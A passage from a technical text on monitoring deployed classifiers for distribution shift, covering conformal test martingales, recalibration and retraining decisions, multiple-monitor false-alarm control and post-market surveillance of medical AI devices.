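| New labels | Standard deviation of the miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 15% | Days if people label everything | Days with a 5% sample |
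|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 11% | ¼ | 5 |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.5% | ½ | 10 |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 1 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | under 0.001% | 5 | 100 |

An operator who wants to end full deferral quickly can set a provisional threshold with 100 labeled examples and a stricter miscoverage target. Aiming for 8% instead of 10% cuts the chance that miscoverage exceeds 15% from 5.5% to 1.2%. Once 1,000 labeled examples are available, the operator can return to the 10% target. With fewer than nine examples, the formula for the 10% target requires a score above the highest one observed, so every prediction set must contain all possible labels.

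### When a new threshold is not enough

A new threshold restores the miss rate as long as later cases are exchangeable with those used to set it. It doesn't make the model any better at separating right labels from wrong ones. Suppose the sorting system has ten categories and the new threshold lets the right label pass 90% of the time. The system files an item only if exactly one label passes, and a person handles all other items. If labels pass independently of each other, the outcome depends on how often each wrong label passes:

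| Chance that a given wrong label passes | Items filed automatically | Errors among filed items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 1% |
| 10% | 39% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | almost none | 90% |

In the last row, the scores contain no information about which label is right. The threshold is still valid, but the system defers almost everything. The miss rate is 10% in every row, so monitoring it doesn't distinguish a good model from a useless one. After recalibrating, the operator therefore has to check the share of deferred items and the errors among the filed ones.

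Medical researchers have compared recalibrating risk models with refitting them. In their work, recalibration usually means changing the model's intercept, which moves every patient's predicted log-odds by the same amount and keeps their ranking. If a rule acts above a certain risk, this is equivalent to moving its threshold. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) found that any regular updating was better than none. Refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well, probably because it has more parameters to estimate. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, likewise found a new intercept more reliable than a full refit when there were few recent outcomes and the error was similar for everyone. They advise choosing the least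 complex update that corrects the observed drift.

These results apply to models that still rank patients well. According to the review *Learning from drops* (2026), recalibration may be enough in that case, but a model may need new coefficients if the relation between its inputs and the outcome has changed substantially. In the sorting system, a higher share of difficult scans probably requires only a new threshold. If the company has redefined its categories, the model has to learn the new definitions.

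Retraining also requires deciding how much old data to keep. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), a study of patients hospitalized with COVID-19, notes that a short window follows changes quickly but may hold too few cases, while a long one reacts slowly. The study used the latest 2,000 patients. In the simulations of *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023), there were often too few new cases to fit a model to them alone. Adding old cases solves that problem, but the paper notes that the proportion of old cases is a subjective choice and can affect the new model.

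### Recalibrating safety classifiers without labels

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests whether a system can recalibrate without waiting for labels. The classifiers judge whether prompts to a language model are harmful, and include two small models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. In the proposed design, an alarm from the monitor switches on a layer that abstains unless the prediction set contains exactly one label. Leong evaluated the monitor and this layer separately.

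The layer weights the 300 old calibration cases to resemble the new prompts, much as WATCH does. A logistic regression is trained to tell old prompts from new ones using the classifier's internal representation of each prompt. Each case's weight is the estimated odds that its prompt is new, limited to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows the gain in coverage over the old threshold, in percentage points. The target coverage was 90%.

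| Classifier | Public jailbreak prompts | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts with adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 16 | 39 | 2 |
| Text-Moderation | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| ShieldGemma | 7.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

Recalibration worked best for DeBERTa on paraphrased prompts, where coverage rose from 39.5% to 78.5%, still short of the target. For the other three classifiers, the weighting failed. The representations contain 768 to 4,096 numbers per prompt, so many that the regression could separate old and new prompts perfectly. It treated every old prompt as completely unlike the new ones and gave them all the minimum weight of 0.1, so the weights carried no information about the shift.

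Some of the small remaining gains come from the formula itself. The new case keeps a weight of 1 while the 300 old ones have a total weight of only 30, which moves the threshold from the 90.3rd to the 93.0th percentile of the old scores. The collapse is also easy to overlook because the effective sample size, a common check on such weights, was at or near its maximum of 300, which normally looks like a good sign.

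Leong then compressed the representations to 32 numbers before the regression. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage reached 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 numbers, and both models' weights collapsed with 128. Leong did not test whether compression restores coverage on the other two kinds of prompt.

The gains in coverage are less well supported than the diagnosis of the collapse. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so the labels changed together with the inputs. Weighting by inputs is not designed to correct that. Leong also did not measure how often the layer abstained, so the gains may have come largely from deferring more prompts. If people can label even 100 random cases, ordinary recalibration is easier to justify than weighting.

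### Two schedules for retraining

Vovk and colleagues turn their tests into two complete schedules. In both, the operator trains the deployed model on all the training data, then splits the same data into three folds for monitoring. As in the wine experiment, each of three martingales starts on one fold and uses a model trained on the other two, so the model has not seen the martingale's first cases.

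Under the variable schedule, the operator chooses a target lifespan for the model, such as a million cases. Retraining starts when two of the three martingales reach 100, or when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics based on them reach a million. If nothing changes, the average lifespan stays near the target. But individual lifespans vary as widely as the run lengths described earlier, which is inconvenient if retraining has to be planned well in advance.

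The fixed schedule sets the retraining date in advance, for instance after a million cases. The operator retrains earlier only if at least two of the three martingales reach 100 or at least two of the three CUSUM statistics reach 400,000. The chance of a false alarm before the planned date is at most 3%. If nothing has changed, each martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the expected number that do is at most 0.03. The probability that two or more do is at most half of that, or 1.5%. This bound holds even though the martingales depend on each other, since they are computed from the same new cases. Each CUSUM statistic also has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm within a million cases at a level of 400,000, so the same argument adds at most another 1.5%.

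Both schedules react slowly to a change that comes after roughly the first thousand cases but long before the planned lifespan ends. The rising CUSUM level described earlier reacts faster to such changes, and Vovk and colleagues note that an operator could simplify the fixed schedule by using only this rising level.

The experiments on the wine data tested the alarms but not whether retraining after an alarm improves later predictions. The schedules also trigger retraining after any detected change in the scores, even a harmless one. An operator with labels should first check whether the error rate has risen and whether a new threshold would be enough.

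### When retraining is worth its cost

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives an example of a detected change that doesn't justify retraining. If prices have changed for studio apartments but not for mansions, a new model is of little use to people who ask about mansions. The paper's algorithm, CARA, weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of keeping an outdated model.

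Suppose that in the sorting system, recalibration leaves the share of automatically filed items at 39%, while retraining would bring it back to 83%. Retraining would then save people 88 decisions a day. If it takes as much effort as 5,000 such decisions, the savings will make up for that effort after 57 days, provided the process doesn't change again before then.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the problem as a series of decisions over T periods. They minimise

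α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates over all periods).

Here α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every decision in one period wrong. They prove that the best plan contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is an upper bound on the difference in error rate between models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. If the sorting system handles 6,000 items a month for 12 months and L is one percentage point, retraining is never worthwhile if it costs more than about 7,260 errors. After a sudden jump, L is large, so the bound rules out few retraining plans.

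Their method forecasts the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained, using a simple regression on past results. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the forecast total cost is lower with retraining than without. The comparison below uses electricity price data. ADWIN triggers retraining when it detects a change in the labels, and the periodic rule retrains at a frequency chosen on earlier data.

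| Rule | Retrainings if cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost | Retrainings if expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm at the 5% level | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Periodic | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Forecast | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The alarm rule retrained equally often whether the retraining cost was low or high, so it retrained too rarely when the cost was low and too often when it was high. Across the whole range of retraining costs, the forecasting method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh.

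This is evidence against retraining automatically after every alarm, but it doesn't make alarms unnecessary. Forecasts help when performance declines in a regular way and labels arrive every period, but they can't predict a new scanner or a redefined category. Regol and colleagues also did not include a risk test with a tolerance, which ignores changes too small to matter. A sensible combination is to let the alarm trigger deferral and recalibration, which are quick and need few resources, and to decide whether to retrain by comparing costs.

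### Updating the model continuously

Some systems adjust the model after every input instead of waiting for an alarm. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses a gambler's bets to control the size of these adjustments. Its method, POEM, needs no labels because it monitors the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly across the classes.

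The software first converts the entropy of each new image into its rank u among entropies from the original data, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The gambler bets against the uniformity of u with the same straight-line function as the Simple Jumper, 1 + ε(u − 0.5), but learns ε from earlier images. Her bet also implies an estimate of the new distribution of ranks:

Q(u) = εu²/2 + (1 − ε/2)u.

The software then changes the model slightly to move the image's entropy towards the old entropy with rank Q(u). If ε is 1 and the rank is 0.80, the target rank is 0.72, and the model becomes a little more confident. If ε is 0, the target equals the current rank and the model does not change.

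Bar and colleagues tested POEM on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. At the highest severity, POEM raised the average accuracy of a vision transformer from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for the best of four competing methods. With an older type of network, it beat that method by only 0.3 points. On unshifted images, ε stayed near zero, so POEM hardly changed the model. The competing methods changed it more and tended to make its probabilities less reliable.

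POEM assumes that the relation between image and label stays the same, so it can't correct a concept shift. A change in label frequencies can also trigger unnecessary adaptation. The gambler's capital stops growing as the model adapts, but this shows only that the model is about as confident as before. The model may still be wrong more often. Each update also changes the nonconformity scores, so a threshold set on the original model loses its guarantee. Continuous updating therefore works best alongside a risk test on a few labelled cases. Bar and colleagues suggest that their monitor could also help decide when to reset a badly adapted model to its original state, but they don't test this.

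### Restarting the monitor

After recalibration, a conformal test martingale must restart with a capital of 1 and a new record that begins with the new calibration scores. If the software kept the old record, the new scores would continue to look unusual and soon cause another alarm. The old scores are also useless after retraining because they came from a different model, so the operator must set aside new labelled cases that were not used in training. With 2,000 labels from after the change, for example, the operator could use 1,000 for training and 1,000 to set the threshold.

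The risk test needs a new baseline, which recalibration provides without extra labels. If the operator sets the threshold on 1,000 independent cases, the Beta distribution of the miss rate gives an upper bound of 11.9% with 97.5% confidence. Adding the 5-point tolerance gives a limit of 16.9%, compared with a limit of 19.3% from applying Hoeffding's bound to a separate sample of 1,000 cases.

The operator should not raise the baseline to the miss rate the system has reached. If the baseline rose to 15% after one alarm, 20% after the next, and so on, every step would stay within the tolerance while the system kept getting worse. A fixed upper limit on the miss rate prevents this.

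Each restart also gives a monitor with a 5% lifetime false-alarm probability another 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the total at 5%, the operator can allow 2.5% for the first run, 1.25% for the second, and so on, though later runs then detect changes more slowly. A Shiryaev–Roberts monitor with level c doesn't need these decreasing limits. Vovk and colleagues cite a proof that if it restarts after every alarm, its long-run false-alarm rate is at most one in c cases.

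If the operator sets the alarm level by simulation, the restarted monitor also needs reference data that resemble real traffic. Leong set the level of a sliding-window monitor on a narrow set of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture of harmless prompts that included conversations, code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the level on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

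## Checking a monitor and recognising its failures

A monitor can give useless alarms even if the proof behind it is correct, because its code may have an error, its score may react to the wrong things, or the data may violate its assumptions. An operator can find most of these problems before launch by running the monitor on recorded cases.

### Three checks before launch

To measure false alarms, the operator runs the monitor on many random shuffles of the labelled cases from before launch. Shuffling makes the cases exchangeable, so a conformal test martingale with a 5% false alarm limit should raise an alarm in at most 5% of the runs. A clearly higher share means that the code or the alarm level is wrong.

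A faulty monitor can pass a check that uses too few runs. If false alarms are allowed in 5% of runs, a monitor that raises them in 10% has a 14% chance of raising three or fewer in 60 runs, which would look acceptable. In 1,000 runs it would raise about 100, clearly more than the 50 allowed.

To check the risk test, the operator should replay recorded hits and misses, drawn at random so that 15% of the cases are misses, which is the worst case that the guarantee covers. A replay of healthy cases could hide a serious error in the code, because at the sorting system's healthy miss rate of 10%, the bet against 15% has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 20 units.

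The operator should also run the same cases once in their original order. If the shuffled runs raise no alarm but the original order does, the cause is probably something in the order, such as drift, a seasonal pattern or dependence between neighbouring cases.

To measure the detection delay, the operator adds a shift of known size. In the sorting example, the operator replaces random hits with recorded misses so that 25% of the cases after a chosen point are misses. A Shiryaev–Roberts monitor with an alarm level of a million should sound an average of about 410 cases after the shift begins. If it takes twice as long, the bet probably fits the shift badly. The operator should repeat the test with a late shift and with a harmless rise to 13% misses. The late shift matters because some monitors lose sensitivity over time. As a control similar to the harmless rise, Podkopaev and Ramdas ran their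 monitor on clean digits as well as corrupted ones, and saw no sign of a decline on the clean ones.

Finally, the operator should check that the score reacts to the errors that matter. The operator can collect serious past errors, such as invoices filed as advertising, and compute their conformal p-values, most of which should be close to 0. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these errors could become ten times as common without changing the distribution that the gambler bets on.

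### What MAPIE's test reports

MAPIE, an open-source Python library for conformal prediction, includes a conformal test martingale, OnlineMartingaleTest. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* demonstrates it on 2,400 artificial cases. The first 720 train the classifier. The test then processes 480 calibration cases, 600 unchanged cases and 600 shifted ones, and rejects exchangeability when the capital passes 20. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed regressor* demonstrates the test on a model that predicts a number.

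Both examples compare the Simple Jumper with a plug-in martingale, which estimates the distribution of the p-values so far and bets on it. The table gives the number of shifted cases before the alarm, calculated from the stopping times in the software's output.

| Model and shift | Simple Jumper | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, subtle | 192 | 409 |
| Classifier, abrupt | 66 | 173 |
| Regression, subtle | 42 | 83 |
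| Regression, abrupt | 15 | 43 |

Neither martingale raised an alarm on the unshifted streams. The Simple Jumper was faster than the plug-in method in all four comparisons, although the classifier example's commentary describes the plug-in method as often faster for abrupt shifts. Each figure comes from a single run, so an operator should test both methods on their own data.

The software reports the decision, the stopping time, and the capital at the alarm and at the end. It can also issue a warning that is easy to misread. After the abrupt shift in the classifier example, the warning gives 428 as the number of times the capital exceeded the threshold. All 428 belong to a single alarm, because the capital first passed the threshold of 20 at case 1,253 and stayed above it through the last case, 1,680.

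The regression example also shows that a test can raise no alarm even when the inputs are far from exchangeable. The inputs rise steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 and the code does not shuffle them, so the model trains on inputs below about 0.34, while the test cases lie between 0.5 and 0.9. This is true even of the stream labelled "exchangeable". The test raises no alarm because its score depends on the prediction errors, and a straight line fits this artificial relation equally well everywhere.

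The examples end at the alarm and leave the user to decide whether the shift is harmful, what to do about it and when to restart the test. According to MAPIE's documentation, the tests are only for labelled cases, so the user also has to supply labels, for example by labelling part of the stream from time to time. MAPIE has a separate test for use before launch on a fixed set of labelled data, which can show whether the calibration cases were in a meaningful order.

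### Seasons and sorted batches

Suppose the sorting system works five days a week, and its miss rate is 14% on Mondays and 9% on other days. The weekly average is 10%, and no day exceeds the 15% limit. But a gambler who knows the pattern can profit from it. With a long record and 200 items a day, her bets would on average turn one unit into more than 20 on the second Monday.

A weekly cycle in the data shows up as a capital curve that climbs at the same time each week while the weekly miss rate stays level. One remedy is to rank each item only among earlier items from the same weekday. Handling a yearly cycle requires at least a full year of calibration data.

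Plots can help to distinguish a seasonal pattern from a lasting change. The *dashi* library (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) draws each period of health data as a point on a map, with similar periods close together. If the data follow a yearly season, the path through the points returns to roughly the same place every twelve months, whereas a lasting change moves the path to a new part of the map.

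Sorted batches cause a similar problem. Suppose a customer uploads 4,000 items at the end of the month, with 3,200 typed documents first and 800 scans last. As in the earlier example, the system misses the right label for 5% of typed documents and 30% of scans, so the average miss rate for the upload is 10%. But during the scans, the bet against a 15% miss rate grows by about 6.6% per item and passes an alarm level of a million after roughly 210 scans.

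In this case the capital rises at the same point in every upload. The scans all come at the end, so shuffling, the remedy given earlier for daily patterns, works only if it is applied to a complete upload.

Shuffling also leaves differences between uploads in place. If each upload comes from a different customer, a difficult customer can still produce a long run of misses. A single fault can also cause one. If a damaged scanner spoils 28 items in a row, the bet multiplies its capital by more than a million. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume independent cases, so their guarantee does not cover such clusters. When items in an upload tend to fail together, the operator can treat the upload's average miss rate as one observation. This gives far fewer observations, but they are closer to independent.

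### A monitor that raised alarms on every real stream

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied a conformal test martingale that controls how a forecasting system updates itself. The system uses a published forecasting model (TiRex, Chronos-2 or TimesFM 2.5) and leaves its parameters unchanged. A small linear model corrects each forecast of the next 96 time steps. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking changing quantities from noisy data, updates this correction after every step.

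The monitor works as follows:

1. It takes the squared forecast error, scaled by the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty, as the score.
2. It ranks the score among the last 250 scores to get a conformal p-value.
3. It bets with an average of 19 power functions, raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, and then resets the capital to 1.
4. After an alarm, it assumes that the data have drifted. It makes the filter adapt faster for 50 steps and resets the filter's estimate of its uncertainty.

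Outside these 50 steps, the monitor reduces or skips updates based on isolated extreme errors. The sliding window and the changing score depart from the textbook method, so Ville's inequality does not formally apply. Han and Qu therefore tested the monitor on synthetic scores drawn independently from one distribution. It raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs in each set-up, fewer than the three that a 5% limit would allow.

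They then used five real datasets on weather, traffic, electricity use and the condition of power transformers. They ran three versions of the monitor, including one attached to a simpler correction method, with three forecasting models and three random seeds. All 135 runs raised at least one alarm, whereas at most about seven would be expected to under a 5% limit. The number of alarms per run ranged from 18 to 1,340.

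The real data may have drifted, so some of these alarms could have been justified. To rule this out, Han and Qu ran the whole system on synthetic data with a fixed pattern and independent noise. It raised alarms in all 60 runs, between 33 and 42 times each. The system's scores therefore broke exchangeability even though the data had not drifted.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found several causes. In the synthetic runs, the filter was still estimating how noisy the data were, and its scores rose as the estimate settled. Fixing the estimate reduced the number of runs with an alarm to between one and three of 60, but it made no difference on the real data.

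Another cause is the overlap between forecasts. The system makes a new 96-step forecast at every step, so successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. One unusual hour therefore affects up to 96 scores in a row, and the test counts each as new evidence. Han and colleagues isolated this effect with synthetic data and a textbook martingale that never resets its capital. It raised an alarm in two or three of 60 runs when each forecast had separate noise, and in 58 or 59 when the targets overlapped.

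The remedy is to test only non-overlapping forecasts. When the monitor used every 96th score on the real data, the number of runs with an alarm fell from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11. A 5% limit would allow only about two, so overlap was not the only problem. Even the errors of the uncorrected forecasting models caused alarms in at least 39 of 45 runs, because errors close in time tend to be similar. In the electricity data, for instance, the scores follow a weekly cycle.

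The same mistake is easy to make in simpler systems. If the operator of the sorting system used the average miss rate over the last 30 days as a daily score, successive scores would share 29 days of data.

### Why repeated alarms can do damage

The alarms on real data do not contradict Ville's inequality, because the scores were not exchangeable. But a monitor that raises an alarm on every stream does not help an operator decide when to act, and raising the alarm level did not fix this. Han and Qu replayed the p-values through Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM detectors with levels of up to 100,000, and both still raised alarms in all 135 runs. At a level of 10,000, the median run had 320 Shiryaev–Roberts alarms, against the one to five expected on exchangeable data.

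The automatic response also made some forecasts worse. Before one difficult moment in the weather data, the monitor raised an alarm every five to ten steps, which kept the filter in its fast-learning state. With TimesFM 2.5, the error at that moment was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two models, the error grew so large that the software stopped all six runs. Further tests showed that resetting the filter's uncertainty estimate caused these failures. They occurred only when the system received all 96 correct values immediately, which cannot happen in real use. With realistic delays, the same runs finished, but the monitored filter was still less accurate than the unmonitored one.

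Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the labels in the traffic data with isolated spikes. The error rose by 373% without protection, by 35% with the full monitor and by only 11% with a simpler version that limited the effect of extreme errors but never responded to drift. None of the versions handled a constant offset over a long block of labels well, so an operator who tests a monitor only with isolated faults would overestimate its robustness.

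Adaptation can also hide a real change from the monitor. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, a detector that monitored the uncorrected model's errors detected an added lasting change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. A detector that monitored the corrected forecasts detected it in none, because the correction had compensated for most of the change. It can therefore be useful for a system that keeps updating itself to also keep a frozen copy of the original model and monitor that copy's errors.

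These results come from one kind of correction on five datasets, so they do not show how often such monitors fail elsewhere. Han and Qu recommend that anyone deploying a monitor report the number of alarms on uncorrupted data, test the actual software on exchangeable data for as long as it will run in deployment, and check the scores for dependence. Their results also suggest testing what happens after a false alarm, because the response may do more harm than the drift it is meant to correct.

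### A failing group inside a healthy average

Suppose 5% of the sorting system's items are handwritten, and new scanning software raises their miss rate from 10% to 60%. If nothing else changes, the overall miss rate is

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%.

This is within the tolerance, so the risk test should not raise an alarm. Even if the system missed the right label for every handwritten item, the overall miss rate would be only 14.5%. A conformal test martingale on the whole stream would also have difficulty detecting the problem. With 1,000 earlier cases and only hits and misses to bet on, the best possible bets could raise the capital to about 21 units.

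In such a case, the overall curve hardly moves while complaints or corrections pile up for one kind of item. The remedy is to choose important groups before launch and give each its own monitor. A baseline of 1,000 cases contains only about 50 handwritten items, so Hoeffding's bound raises their limit by 19 percentage points to 34%. At a miss rate of 60%, the best bet would still reach 40 units after about 27 handwritten items, or about 530 items overall, which takes less than three days. But a rise to 30%, which is below that limit, would probably go unnoticed, so small groups need extra labelled cases in the baseline.

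The operator may not know in advance which group the model will fail on. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, suggest testing for a change in the joint distribution of inputs and prediction correctness. This test can detect rising errors in one group even if another group improves enough to keep the average constant. They also propose searching for the group with the largest decline in performance, among groups above a minimum size.

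Such a search will often find a group that looks bad only by chance. If the operator compares 20 groups of 50 items, all with a true miss rate of 10%, there is about a 70% chance that at least one has an observed miss rate of 18% or more. The operator should therefore confirm the result on new items from the same group before changing the system.

### Several monitors and one error allowance

Running a separate monitor for each group also makes false alarms more likely. If 20 independent monitors each have a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The typical sign of this problem is a series of alarms from different monitors, none of them confirmed by new data.

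Running several tests on one stream can also raise the overall probability of a false alarm. MAPIE recommends combining tests that are sensitive to different kinds of change. In its classifier example, two martingales each run at the 5% level, so an operator who acts on an alarm from either accepts a false-alarm probability of up to 10%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the false-alarm allowance among the monitors. With 20 monitors, each gets 0.25% and raises an alarm at 400 units instead of 20. For a jump to 25% against a known limit of 15%, detection then takes about 88 more cases from the affected group. Monitors designed for an average run length need the same correction. If 20 monitors each check every item and average one false alarm per million items, the operator will see one about every 50,000 items.

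An operator who only needs to know whether anything is wrong can average the capitals of all the monitors. If nothing is wrong, the average is still an e-process, so an alarm raised when it reaches 20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, even if the monitors depend on each other. The average does not identify the failing group, but the group with the highest capital is a good one to check first.

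With many monitors, it can be more practical to limit the expected share of alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues mention a method for this called e-BH. It finds the largest k for which the k highest capitals among K monitors are all at least K/(k × α). With 20 monitors and α at 5%, a monitor needs 400 units to raise an alarm alone, but four monitors can raise alarms together with 100 units each. The method is therefore more sensitive when several groups fail together, but it gives less protection against a single false alarm.

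### Monitoring practice in digital health

Dolin and colleagues say that clinicians monitor medical AI by manually checking its average performance from time to time, so a decline may harm patients before anyone notices it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages statistically valid monitoring after release, but Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for it.

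The figure matches the review that they cite, but it measures only what public summaries report. Of the 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 whose summaries were reviewed, 62 (9.0%) had a summary containing a prospective study for surveillance after release. A company may monitor its device without mentioning this in the summary, so the true share with a surveillance plan could be higher. The figure is also becoming dated. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's list, last updated on September 4, 2026, contained 1,614 authorisations.

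*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes the company may make to its model without a new application. Reports of harm are a poor substitute for monitoring. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's adverse event database and found that much of the information on AI devices was missing, vague or inaccurate.

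Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals run tests in sequence to find out first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance, and finally which patients are affected. They prefer ordinary two-sample tests to conformal martingales, partly because patients at the same hospital or under the same treatment are not exchangeable. But their tests assume that cases within each period are independent, and correlations among these patients can violate that assumption.

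Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends monthly reviews for routine monitoring, under a surveillance plan that names the performance measures, patient groups, minimum sample sizes and responses to an alarm. With an ordinary test at the 5% level on each month's patients, a stable device would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An anytime-valid test would avoid this increase and carry evidence over from one month to the next.
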